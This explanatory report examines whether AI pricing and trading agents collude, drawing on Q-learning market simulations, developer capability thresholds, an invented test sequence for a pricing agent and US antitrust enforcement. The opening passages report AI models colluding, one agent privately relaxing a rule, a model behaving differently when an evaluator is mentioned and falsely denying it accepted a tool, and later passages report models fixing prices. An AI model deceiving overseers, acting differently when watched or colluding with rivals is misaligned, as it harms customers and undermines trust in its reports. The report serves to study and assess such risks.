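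A disposition that nearly every model shares cannot predict which ones will collude. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) cites a non-market experiment by Shi and colleagues in which ten models colluded in 94% of runs, either by agreement or because one agent privately relaxed a rule. Even a perfect measure of willingness to collude would have had little variation to explain in that setting.

The 2026 models also changed their answers when the prompt mentioned an outside evaluator. Sonnet 5 then refused the neutral tools as well, even when the prompt said the evaluator could not see its decision. In a follow-up, agents that had accepted a tool had to report publicly whether they had accepted one. Sonnet 5 denied it every time observers could see only that report, whereas Opus 5 never denied it.

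## Can agents collude without strategic capability?

Strategic capability isn't necessary for collusion, because some programs reach collusive profits although they can't predict a rival's next move, compare long-run plans or care about anyone. The most detailed evidence for this comes from simulated financial markets.

### Traders that learn by trial and error

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated two speculators who know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. They buy when that value is above its long-run average and sell when it is below. Their orders move the price against them, so they collude by trading less. They profit at the expense of noise traders, who place random orders, and uninformed investors, who buy whenever the price is below the long-run average. A market maker sets the price.

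If there are many uninformed investors, each unit traded moves the price by a roughly fixed amount λ. Suppose the asset is worth d more than average. Two competing speculators each buy d/(3λ) units and earn d²/(9λ). In a cartel, each buys d/(4λ) units and earns d²/(8λ). Perfect collusion thus cuts trading by a quarter and raises profit by an eighth. With the paper's main settings, each speculator would earn about 49 per period under competition and 55 in a cartel.

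Both speculators were Q-learning programs, which keep a table of estimates. For every situation, defined by the last price, the asset's last value and its current value, the table lists how much each of 15 order sizes should earn. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

**new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)**

The discount factor is 0.95, and the forgetting rate, which sets how quickly new results displace old ones, is 0.01. The program usually picks the order size with the highest estimate but sometimes picks one at random, which it does less often as training goes on. It does not model its rival or even represent that a rival exists.

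Each condition had 1,000 runs, and a run ended only when neither program had changed its strategy for a million periods. Economists still disagree about whether collusion among Q-learning programs would persist with longer training or different timing of moves.

### Learning to punish without foresight

When noise traders placed only small orders, the programs learned to trade cautiously but switch to heavy trading after a suspiciously large price move, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial intelligence".

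1. At first, the programs mostly pick order sizes at random. Against a rival that does the same, large orders earn more than small ones, so they get higher estimates.
2. As random picks become rarer, both programs place large orders. Together these push the price close to the asset's value, profits fall, and the estimates for large orders sink in every situation.
3. In situations that follow a moderate price move, the estimate for large orders eventually drops below the one for small orders. Both programs switch to small orders, which earn more and keep the next price move moderate, so the habit reinforces itself.
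4. In situations that follow a large price move, large orders still have the higher estimate. If one program trades too much, the price jumps, and both trade heavily in the next period.

To test for punishment, the researchers added a surprise order to the market after training. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade caused no reaction. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% each led the programs to trade more heavily in the next period, by about the same amount, and the reaction faded one period later. Removing the last price from the programs' table, so that neither could detect a deviation, lowered the collusion index from about 0.75 to zero.

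These programs would fail any general test of planning, yet in their own market they behaved much as a planner would. They had a memory of the last price, a discount factor of 0.95 and a lot of practice. Random exploration alone tried each order size about 1.3 million times on average. Practice can therefore replace foresight, but what the programs learn may not transfer. In the strategy-graph simulations described earlier, learning programs lost most of their collusion when they were paired with new partners.

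### Learning caution from bad luck

When noise traders placed large orders, the trading programs could no longer tell from the price whether a rival had traded too much, but they still made collusive profits. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity" and attribute it to a bias that makes the programs discard aggressive trading too soon.

Suppose a program places a large buy order and the noise traders happen to buy as well. The price jumps, the program loses money, and it sharply lowers its estimate for large orders. Because it mostly picks orders with high estimates, it rarely tries a large order again, so the estimate stays too low. If the noise traders sell instead, the program makes an unusually large profit and its estimate rises too high. But it then keeps placing large orders, and later results correct the error.

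This bias affects large orders more because a random price move changes profit in proportion to the size of the order. In the noisy market, with an asset worth 1 more than average, a typical random shock changes the profit on a competitive order by about 33 and on a cartel-sized order by 25. If the rival trades cautiously, the competitive order earns only about 7 more on average than the cartel-sized one, and a few unlucky periods can hide that advantage. Once both programs have given up on large orders, both earn more.

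In both kinds of market, one trained program was forced to trade aggressively for one period. It earned more in that period at its rival's expense, but the rival retaliated only in the quiet market.

| | Little noise (standard deviation 0.1) | Much noise (standard deviation 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Profit per speculator | About 54 | About 54 |
| Who loses | Uninformed investors: 108 | Uninformed investors: 88; noise traders: 20 |
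| After one program trades aggressively | Both trade aggressively in the next period | No reaction |
| Effect of a higher discount factor | More collusion | Almost none |
| Effect of more noise | Less collusion | More collusion |

Collusion is strongest at the two extremes of noise. Price triggers dominated when the standard deviation of the random orders was below about 3, and the learning bias dominated above about 20. With few uninformed investors, only the learning bias appeared, however small the random orders were. In that setting, the market maker tries to infer the asset's value from the orders, so speculators trade cautiously to protect their information. The random orders then hide whatever the price could reveal about a rival.

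In the Wharton interview *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Dou said that the collusion in noisy markets had surprised the team. He said it arises when the programs' learning capacity is low relative to the complexity of the environment. This kind of collusion does not depend on patience, memory or prediction, which selfish sellers need in order to collude under the theory of repeated games.

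### Experiments that move together

Sellers can also end up with high prices because their pricing programs ignore rivals' prices. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studies programs that experiment with prices and treat sales as if they depended only on the seller's own price. Two programs that follow the same rule and see similar results tend to try the same prices at the same time. Each then loses few customers when it raises its price, because its rival's price has gone up too.

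Suppose two sellers in the standard market try only the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92. If their choices are unrelated, a seller earns 29.5 on average at 1.47 and 22.8 at 1.92, so each learns to charge 1.47. If their prices always match, a seller earns 22.3 at 1.47 and 33.75 at 1.92. The higher price earns more on average when their prices match more than about 69% of the time.

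This kind of collusion weakens when sales data are noisy, because the two programs see different results, their experiments become less correlated, and prices end up near the competitive level. Dou and colleagues list the paper among several in which algorithms earn high profits without punishment, and object that most of these papers restrict what the algorithms can do. Their own programs could condition on past prices and so could have learned to punish, which makes their result in noisy markets harder to dismiss as a product of the design.

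### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) goes further by showing that prices can stay high without sellers making mistakes. One seller commits to a learning program with a "no-regret" guarantee, so over time it earns about as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. A second seller then chooses how to price against that program. The paper proves that prices stay well above the competitive level whenever the second seller earns at least as much as it would by pricing at random.

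Suppose two sellers offer an identical product that costs nothing to make, and a buyer will pay up to 1 for it. In a single round, competition would drive the price to 0. But if the second seller draws its price uniformly at random between 0 and 1 every round, the first makes the sale at price p with probability 1 − p. It earns p(1 − p) on average, so it learns to charge 0.50, and the buyer pays 0.375 on average. Neither seller is punishing the other, because the second ignores its rival's prices and the first lowers its price only when a lower one would have earned more.

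The random seller has no strategic capability, and the learning program only needs to track which prices would have done well. The proof also covers a more capable second seller, which could earn more than the random one.

### Is it collusion if nobody fears retaliation?

In the opinion column *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objects that collusion means a secret agreement, so programs without agreement or intent cannot collude. This definition would exclude all tacit collusion, including the price-trigger strategies that economists have studied in human markets for decades.

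A narrower objection is that collusion, even when tacit, requires deterrence. In the noisy market, a speculator that traded more would have earned more and faced no retaliation, so it held back by mistake. Dou and colleagues concede that this may not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the term. But Dou and colleagues' own definition requires only that profits exceed the competitive level and that each agent could gain in the short run by deviating, at the others' expense. The noisy market meets both conditions.

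If collusion means conduct that rewards restraint and punishes undercutting, the objection succeeds, because the speculators in the noisy market, the sellers with matching experiments and the random seller are not colluding. A regulator that staged a price cut and watched for retaliation would clear them all. Capability matters somewhat more under this definition, since an agent must at least be able to notice a deviation and respond to it. But the price-trigger programs show that an agent can learn this response through practice, without working out why it is profitable.

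If collusion means harm to customers or other outsiders, strategic capability is not necessary for it. Outsiders lose about 108 per period in both the quiet and the noisy market. They would lose about 98 to speculators who competed, so collusion costs them about 10. Dou and colleagues also find that, however the programs came to collude, prices reveal less about the asset's value and orders move prices more.

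The two definitions also imply different remedies. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting a program's memory or complexity may prevent price triggers but worsen the learning bias in noisy markets.

A definition of collusion based on harm must account for errors that reduce harm as well as errors that increase it. Some of the weaker language models in the standard market sold below cost, which helped buyers. The bias in the trading market always favors the speculators because large orders carry the most risk, but the same bias need not raise prices in a shop. If random changes in demand scale all sales up or down, a seller that undercuts by dropping its price from 1.92 to 1.66 faces profit swings about 22% larger, so bad luck would discourage undercutting. If the changes instead add or remove a fixed number of customers whatever the price, each lost customer costs the seller 0.92 at the high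 price and 0.66 at the low one, so bad luck would discourage high prices.

### Would a more capable rival end the high prices?

A capable speculator should notice that its cautious rival never retaliates. Its best reply is to trade 1.5 times the cartel amount, which would earn it about 62 per period instead of 55. The rival's profit would fall to about 41, below what it would earn under competition. But the pair's collusion index would still be 0.44, because trading even more would reduce the capable speculator's own profit.

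The same is true of prices. Against a seller stuck at 1.92, the most profitable price for one round is 1.66, and a capable rival will stay there if the stuck seller never moves. Buyers then pay less than before but more than the competitive 1.47, and the index is 0.72. Prices fall further when the exploited seller's owner sees the poor results and retrains or replaces the program.

In a March 2025 version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that speculators' programs may stay simple because, if one speculator adopted a better algorithm, the others would have to follow, and in the end nobody would earn much. They tested this by letting the programs learn their own forgetting rate, where a lower rate means slower but more accurate learning. Sometimes both programs settled on less accurate learning, although either could have earned more by improving alone.

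I expect this result to apply poorly to firms, since a manager who sees that better software would immediately raise profits has good reason to buy it.

A firm would hold back only if it expected its rivals to match the upgrade, and the simple programs lack the foresight to work that out.

A capable rival can also have reasons to sustain high prices. If a seller always undercuts a no-regret learner, the learner comes to charge less, so the seller does better by allowing high prices. In pricing experiments by Bichler and colleagues, one language-model agent undercut learning programs that were still exploring high prices, while another matched a simple program's price until both reached the maximum.

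### Could collusion fall before it rises?

In the noisy trading market, programs that learn better collude less. The March 2025 version reports that collusive profits rise with the forgetting rate, and it treats a lower rate as a sign of a more intelligent program. When the rate is close enough to zero, the programs learn that aggressive trading is profitable.

More advanced agents may collude again by other means. Goldstein's slides for the European Central Bank summarise a follow-up paper on trading agents that plan ahead instead of only reacting. These agents learned to buy heavily together, creating a bubble, and then to sell together, causing a crash.

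These results suggest a U-shaped relation between capability and collusive profit in noisy markets. The least capable agents would earn collusive profits by mistake, somewhat better ones would compete, and the best would collude on purpose. Nobody has traced the whole curve in a single market, and the planning agents faced a different problem from the simple ones. In quiet markets, the least capable agents may not earn collusive profits, since the programs there earned nothing extra until they could remember the last price.

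The evidence from language models is too thin to settle the question. In Lee's markets with four copies of one model, the collusion index, which reflects the sellers' success, rose steadily with the cost of the model, a rough guide to its capability. The average price, which reflects harm to buyers, followed no steady trend and was highest for the cheapest model. The apparent relation between capability and collusion therefore depends on the measure. Lee tested only four models, so either result could be chance.

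## How should capability enter an assessment of collusion risk?

In noisy markets, simple programs may overcharge by mistake, somewhat better ones may compete, and the best may collude on purpose. An assessor therefore can't infer collusion risk directly from a capability score, but can use the score to help decide which agents need more testing. The large AI developers already tie safety rules to capability, and their rules show where this approach works.

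### How developers use capability thresholds

Under a capability threshold, a developer names an ability that could lead to severe harm, tests new models for it, and adds safeguards if a model has it. Anthropic's first policy also included a promise to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready before its models reached the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in force since July 2026, separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

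The if-then logic is clearest in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The company works out how a model could cause severe harm, then sets a "critical capability level" at the minimum set of abilities the model would need. It considers the risk acceptable if a model reaches none of these levels, because such a model should lack those abilities.

| Developer | Abilities covered |
|---|---|
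| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons; help with novel ones; sabotage in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Google DeepMind | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; stealth; automated AI research |
| OpenAI | Help with biological or chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI self-improvement |

The OpenAI row comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that in September the company still applied the framework's Critical level to GPT-6 Astra.

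Propensity usually enters these assessments late. While the risk of sabotage is merely plausible, Anthropic accepts that the case for low risk may rest mainly on what a model can't do. Once inability is harder to show, it expects other evidence, such as monitoring and signs that the model lacks the propensity to deceive. That point may come soon, since Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that ruling out one of its research thresholds was becoming harder and more subjective. Google DeepMind lets a model that has reached its stealth level pass if the model is very unlikely to have dangerous propensities. OpenAI now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

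### No threshold for collusion

The table doesn't include collusion or any other ability whose harm arises only when several agents interact. The frameworks target catastrophes, which Anthropic illustrates with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI tracks an ability only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Collusion to overcharge for hotel rooms would probably not be severe enough to qualify, and courts can order compensation for it. It is reasonable for these frameworks to leave out collusion, but somebody else then has to assess it.

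AI developers publish few tests that would help assess collusion risk. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) found that Vending-Bench Arena was the only multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, the documents published with new models, apart from some basic capability tests for Opus 5. He cites a warning in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) that groups of agents may develop dangerous capabilities or goals "that cannot be ascribed to any individual", and adds that groups can also lack good properties that each member has. An AI seller that prices responsibly when tested alone may therefore behave differently when competing against a copy of itself.

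A general capability measure would not be enough to assess collusion risk. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI proposed in November 2026 that developers agree on shared thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Two models with the same perplexity could still set very different prices.

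### Two shortcuts that fail

An assessment shouldn't clear an agent of collusion risk just because it can't plan. Google DeepMind's rule of clearing models that lack a necessary ability is sound when the harm requires that ability, since a model that knows no virology can't help anyone design a virus. But collusion doesn't require planning, because programs that learn by trial and error have reached collusive profits without it. Testing whether an agent can remember a rival's price wouldn't solve the problem either, since the learning bias in noisy markets works without memory.

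An agent's ability to plan does not by itself show that it will collude. The 32-billion-parameter model raised prices when told to be patient but priced competitively when told that only the current round mattered, though its ability was the same both times.

Ordinary business language may have a similar effect. Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, had Google's Gemini run two firms that each chose how much to make of two products. The firms split the market after two rounds when told to produce efficiently, each dominating one product, but had only partly specialised by round five when told to dominate the competition. Jain and Kiran describe one ten-round run per prompt and report no prices, so chance could explain the difference and the cost to customers is unknown.

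Training also matters, though it is unclear how much. Anderson writes that the cartels and other misconduct disappeared when Anthropic left certain business training out of Opus 4.8. Andon Labs found that the model still fixed prices, but less often.

A planning test can help an authority choose which agents to investigate, even though it can't settle which ones to clear or ban. In an invented example, 40 of 100 pricing agents pass the test. Of those 40, 20 would overcharge customers in a real market, as would 9 of the 60 that fail. If the authority cleared every agent that failed, it would miss those 9, and if it banned every agent that passed, it would ban 20 harmless ones. But if it could run only 40 full market tests, it would find 20 of the 29 overcharging agents by testing those that passed, and about 12 by choosing at random. This advantage would shrink if agents that failed the planning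 test overcharged more often.

### A sequence of tests

A market test takes a lot of computation. Two copies of an agent that play 300 rounds, repeated 20 times, make 12,000 pricing decisions under a single set of conditions. Smaller tests can come first and show which conditions matter. An agent that fails them should go straight to the market test, because an incompetent agent can also hurt customers.

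Suppose a retailer is considering a pricing agent called Tally. The benchmarks below come from the standard market, but Tally and its results are invented.

The tester first makes Tally the only seller. The best price is 1.80, and Tally settles at 1.77, which earns over 99% of the maximum profit. Tally can find a profitable price on its own, so the tester continues with the assessment.

Next, the tester gives Tally the demand formula and a rival's price, and asks which price would earn the most this round. When the rival charges 1.92, 1.60 or 1.30, the right answer is 1.66, 1.53 or 1.40, respectively. Tally answers 1.68, 1.52 and 1.41. If Tally later holds its price above these levels, it won't be because it can't calculate the best one, so the tester decides to check for punishment.

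For that test, a scripted rival charges 1.85 until Tally has settled at 1.85 too. A seller concerned only with the current round would have undercut to 1.63. The rival then drops to 1.60 for three rounds, and from the next round Tally responds with 1.40, lower than the 1.53 that would earn it the most in that round. Over the three rounds the rival earns about 73, compared with 100 if it had not cut its price. This shows that Tally can make undercutting unprofitable, but the tester still needs to find out whether it does so to increase its later profit.

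The tester can answer that by varying the chance of another round. It tells Tally that the chance is 0%, 10% or 95%, and runs it against a copy of itself. In theory, the highest prices that selfish sellers could sustain are 1.47, 1.60 and 1.92 respectively. Tally's average prices are 1.48, 1.57 and 1.80. An agent that took a low number as a cue to price low would be unlikely to come so close to 1.60 in the 10% case. The tester concludes that short trials would make Tally look safer than it is, and sets a 95% chance of another round for the market test.

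The tester then measures Tally's cooperativeness. Tally cooperates in 6 of 50 one-round prisoner's dilemmas, and in 5 of 50 more where the players' gains from cooperating come at a bystander's expense. Goodwill toward rivals is therefore unlikely to explain its prices. The low score doesn't reduce the need for a market test, but it affects which remedy to try. Telling Tally to care less about its rivals would probably achieve little. Hiding their prices would make it harder for Tally to punish them, so the tester adds a condition with those prices hidden.

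The final test measures what customers lose. In the standard market, the benefit to every 100 potential buyers, meaning what the products are worth to them minus what they pay, is

**25 × ln[e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]**

where ln is the natural logarithm. This comes to about 72 at the competitive price and 33 at the monopoly price. Before the test, the retailer and the tester agree that customers may lose at most 5 per round compared with competition.

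| Market | Average prices | Customers' loss per 100 potential buyers, per round |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Tally, rival's price visible | 1.80 and 1.80 | 29 |
| Tally and a program that maximises current profit, rival's price visible | 1.64 and 1.55 | 11 |
| Two copies of Tally, rival's price hidden | 1.50 and 1.50 | 3 |
| Tally and the same program, rival's price hidden | 1.49 and 1.48 | 1 |

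The retailer rejects Tally with visible prices and approves a limited trial with hidden ones. It will repeat the market test whenever the model, its instructions or its likely rivals change. In the worst case, the two sellers together gain about 21 of the 29 that customers lose. The rest is lost because some customers who would have bought at competitive prices don't buy.

The assessment shouldn't end when an agent fails the early tests, because an incompetent agent can still harm customers. Two copies of an agent stuck at a price of 2.50 would cost customers about 66 per round, more than twice as much as Tally, while earning less than competitive sellers. A tester who looked only for planning, punishment or high profits would miss them.

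### A fair comparison of the two predictors

The sequence assesses one agent. To find out whether capability or cooperativeness better predicts collusion, a study would have to test many models for both and then run them in the same markets. The capability score should come from games other than pricing, because otherwise the study would partly be using pricing behavior to predict pricing behavior.

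For a single correlation r, a standard approximation gives the number of models needed as

**3 + (2.80 ÷ arctanh r)²**

where arctanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. The 2.80 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and gives 80% power, meaning that four studies in five would detect a real correlation of that size. A correlation of 0.5 takes about 29 models. Affonso's comparison of cooperation games, the largest so far, covered 25.

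Comparing the two predictors takes many more models because capability and cooperativeness may be correlated. For example, capability might correlate 0.5 with collusion, cooperativeness might correlate 0.3 with it, and the two scores might correlate 0.4 with each other.

| What the study tries to detect | Models needed |
|---|---|
| Capability predicts collusion | 29 |
| Capability adds information to cooperativeness (the weak form) | 40 |
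| Capability correlates more strongly with collusion than cooperativeness does | 185 |
| Cooperativeness adds information to capability (which would refute the strong form) | 490 |

A study of 40 models could therefore support the weak form but could hardly test the strong one. It would probably miss a small contribution from cooperativeness, so finding no significant contribution would be only weak evidence that there is none.

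Noisy scores increase the number of models needed. Suppose that 70% of the variation in capability scores and 60% of the variation in collusion scores reflects real differences between models, and the rest is chance. A true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.32, and detecting it would take more than 70 models. Many of the existing market studies ran each model fewer than ten times per condition, so their scores are probably noisy. Running each model more times would be an easy way to reduce the noise.

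Models from one developer are also not independent, because they share training data and methods. Suppose a study tests 40 models, five from each of eight developers. If two models from the same developer typically have a correlation of 0.5 in the traits under study, the 40 carry roughly as much information as 40 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5), or about 13, independent models. A study of 13 models could reliably detect a correlation between traits only if it were about 0.7 or stronger.

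Researchers can partly separate capability from disposition by comparing different sizes, generations and reasoning settings of one developer's models. This controls for whatever those models have in common. Researchers could also train variants of one model to be more or less cooperative, as Lu and colleagues did, which would break the link between ability and disposition.

As a last check, researchers would fit the forecast on seven developers' models, use it to predict how much the eighth developer's models collude, and repeat this until each developer had been left out once. Leaving out one model at a time would be too easy a test, because other models from the same developer would still be in the data. A capability score belongs in screening if it predicts collusion better than both the cooperativeness score and a forecast that gives every model the average.

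### Changing the market instead of the model

To limit collusion, a buyer may not need to know which bidders are capable. In the auctions of *Tacit Bidder-Side Collusion*, where language models chose when to accept a posted payout, prices were above the competitive level with few bidders and returned to it as the number of bidders grew. The paper concludes that changing the market's structure can work better than limiting the models' capabilities.

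The paper also derives a threshold for when collusion can last. A simplified auction shows why the number of bidders matters. Suppose that the payout for a job rises until someone accepts it, and that n identical bidders all wait for the top payout and win equally often. A bidder who accepts slightly early takes the whole profit once, but after that nobody waits. The incentive is the same as for undercutting when products are identical, so the threshold is again 1 − 1/n. Bidders need a discount factor of at least 0.67 in a group of three, 0.80 in a group of five and 0.90 in a group of ten. With a discount factor of 0.95, a group of 20 could in theory keep colluding. If the AI bidders were that patient, a return to competition in groups of fewer than 20 would suggest that they had trouble coordinating, as language-model sellers did when more of them shared a market. More capable bidders might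 coordinate in larger groups, so a buyer would have to check again after each new generation of models.

Unlike a capability limit, adding bidders doesn't require the buyer to test any model, and it works against simple learners that the limit would let through. But the evidence for it comes from simulated auctions, and in the pricing experiments five sellers still charged more than they would have under competition. Some markets have room for only two or three firms. If the new bidders all run the same model, they may also settle more easily on the same moment to accept.

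### What American enforcers look for

US antitrust enforcers ask whether competitors agreed, which is a different question from whether their software is capable. Glad, the official in charge of criminal antitrust enforcement, set out the Justice Department's view in the 2026 speech *Old Crime, New Code*. He said that competitors who would break the law by sharing pricing plans in a hotel suite also break it if they share them through an algorithm.

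His main example is RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Under a November 2025 settlement, RealPage may use only rental data at least twelve months old, may not report rents for any area smaller than a state, and must accept a court-appointed monitor. The settlement leaves algorithmic pricing legal but restricts the flow of competitors' private data.

Glad described the legal test as a wheel, with the software as the hub, the firms that use it as the spokes, and an agreement among those firms as the rim. If there is such an agreement, the arrangement can fall under the per se rule, which condemns price-fixing without studying its effects on the market. Courts dismissed two hotel-pricing cases mainly because the plaintiffs hadn't alleged an agreement among the hotels. In December 2024, a court in Seattle let a similar case against another software company, Yardi, go ahead.

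Glad suggested that a language model could become a hub if competitors give it confidential data, the provider trains on that data, and the competitors know this. He said he was not previewing a theory for criminal charges. On his account, two retailers that each run their own copy of Tally and read only public prices would seem to lack a rim, even if their customers lose 29 per round.

Agents that email each other to fix a price are a harder case, because they do make an agreement, perhaps without any person knowing. Glad looks for intent in the people who chose to feed the system and rely on it. He expects firms to have asked, before deploying such tools, whether they make it easier to coordinate with competitors. He said a criminal case depends on what people knew and what they did with that knowledge. A firm that ran a market test, watched its agent propose a cartel and deployed it anyway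 would find it hard to claim ignorance.
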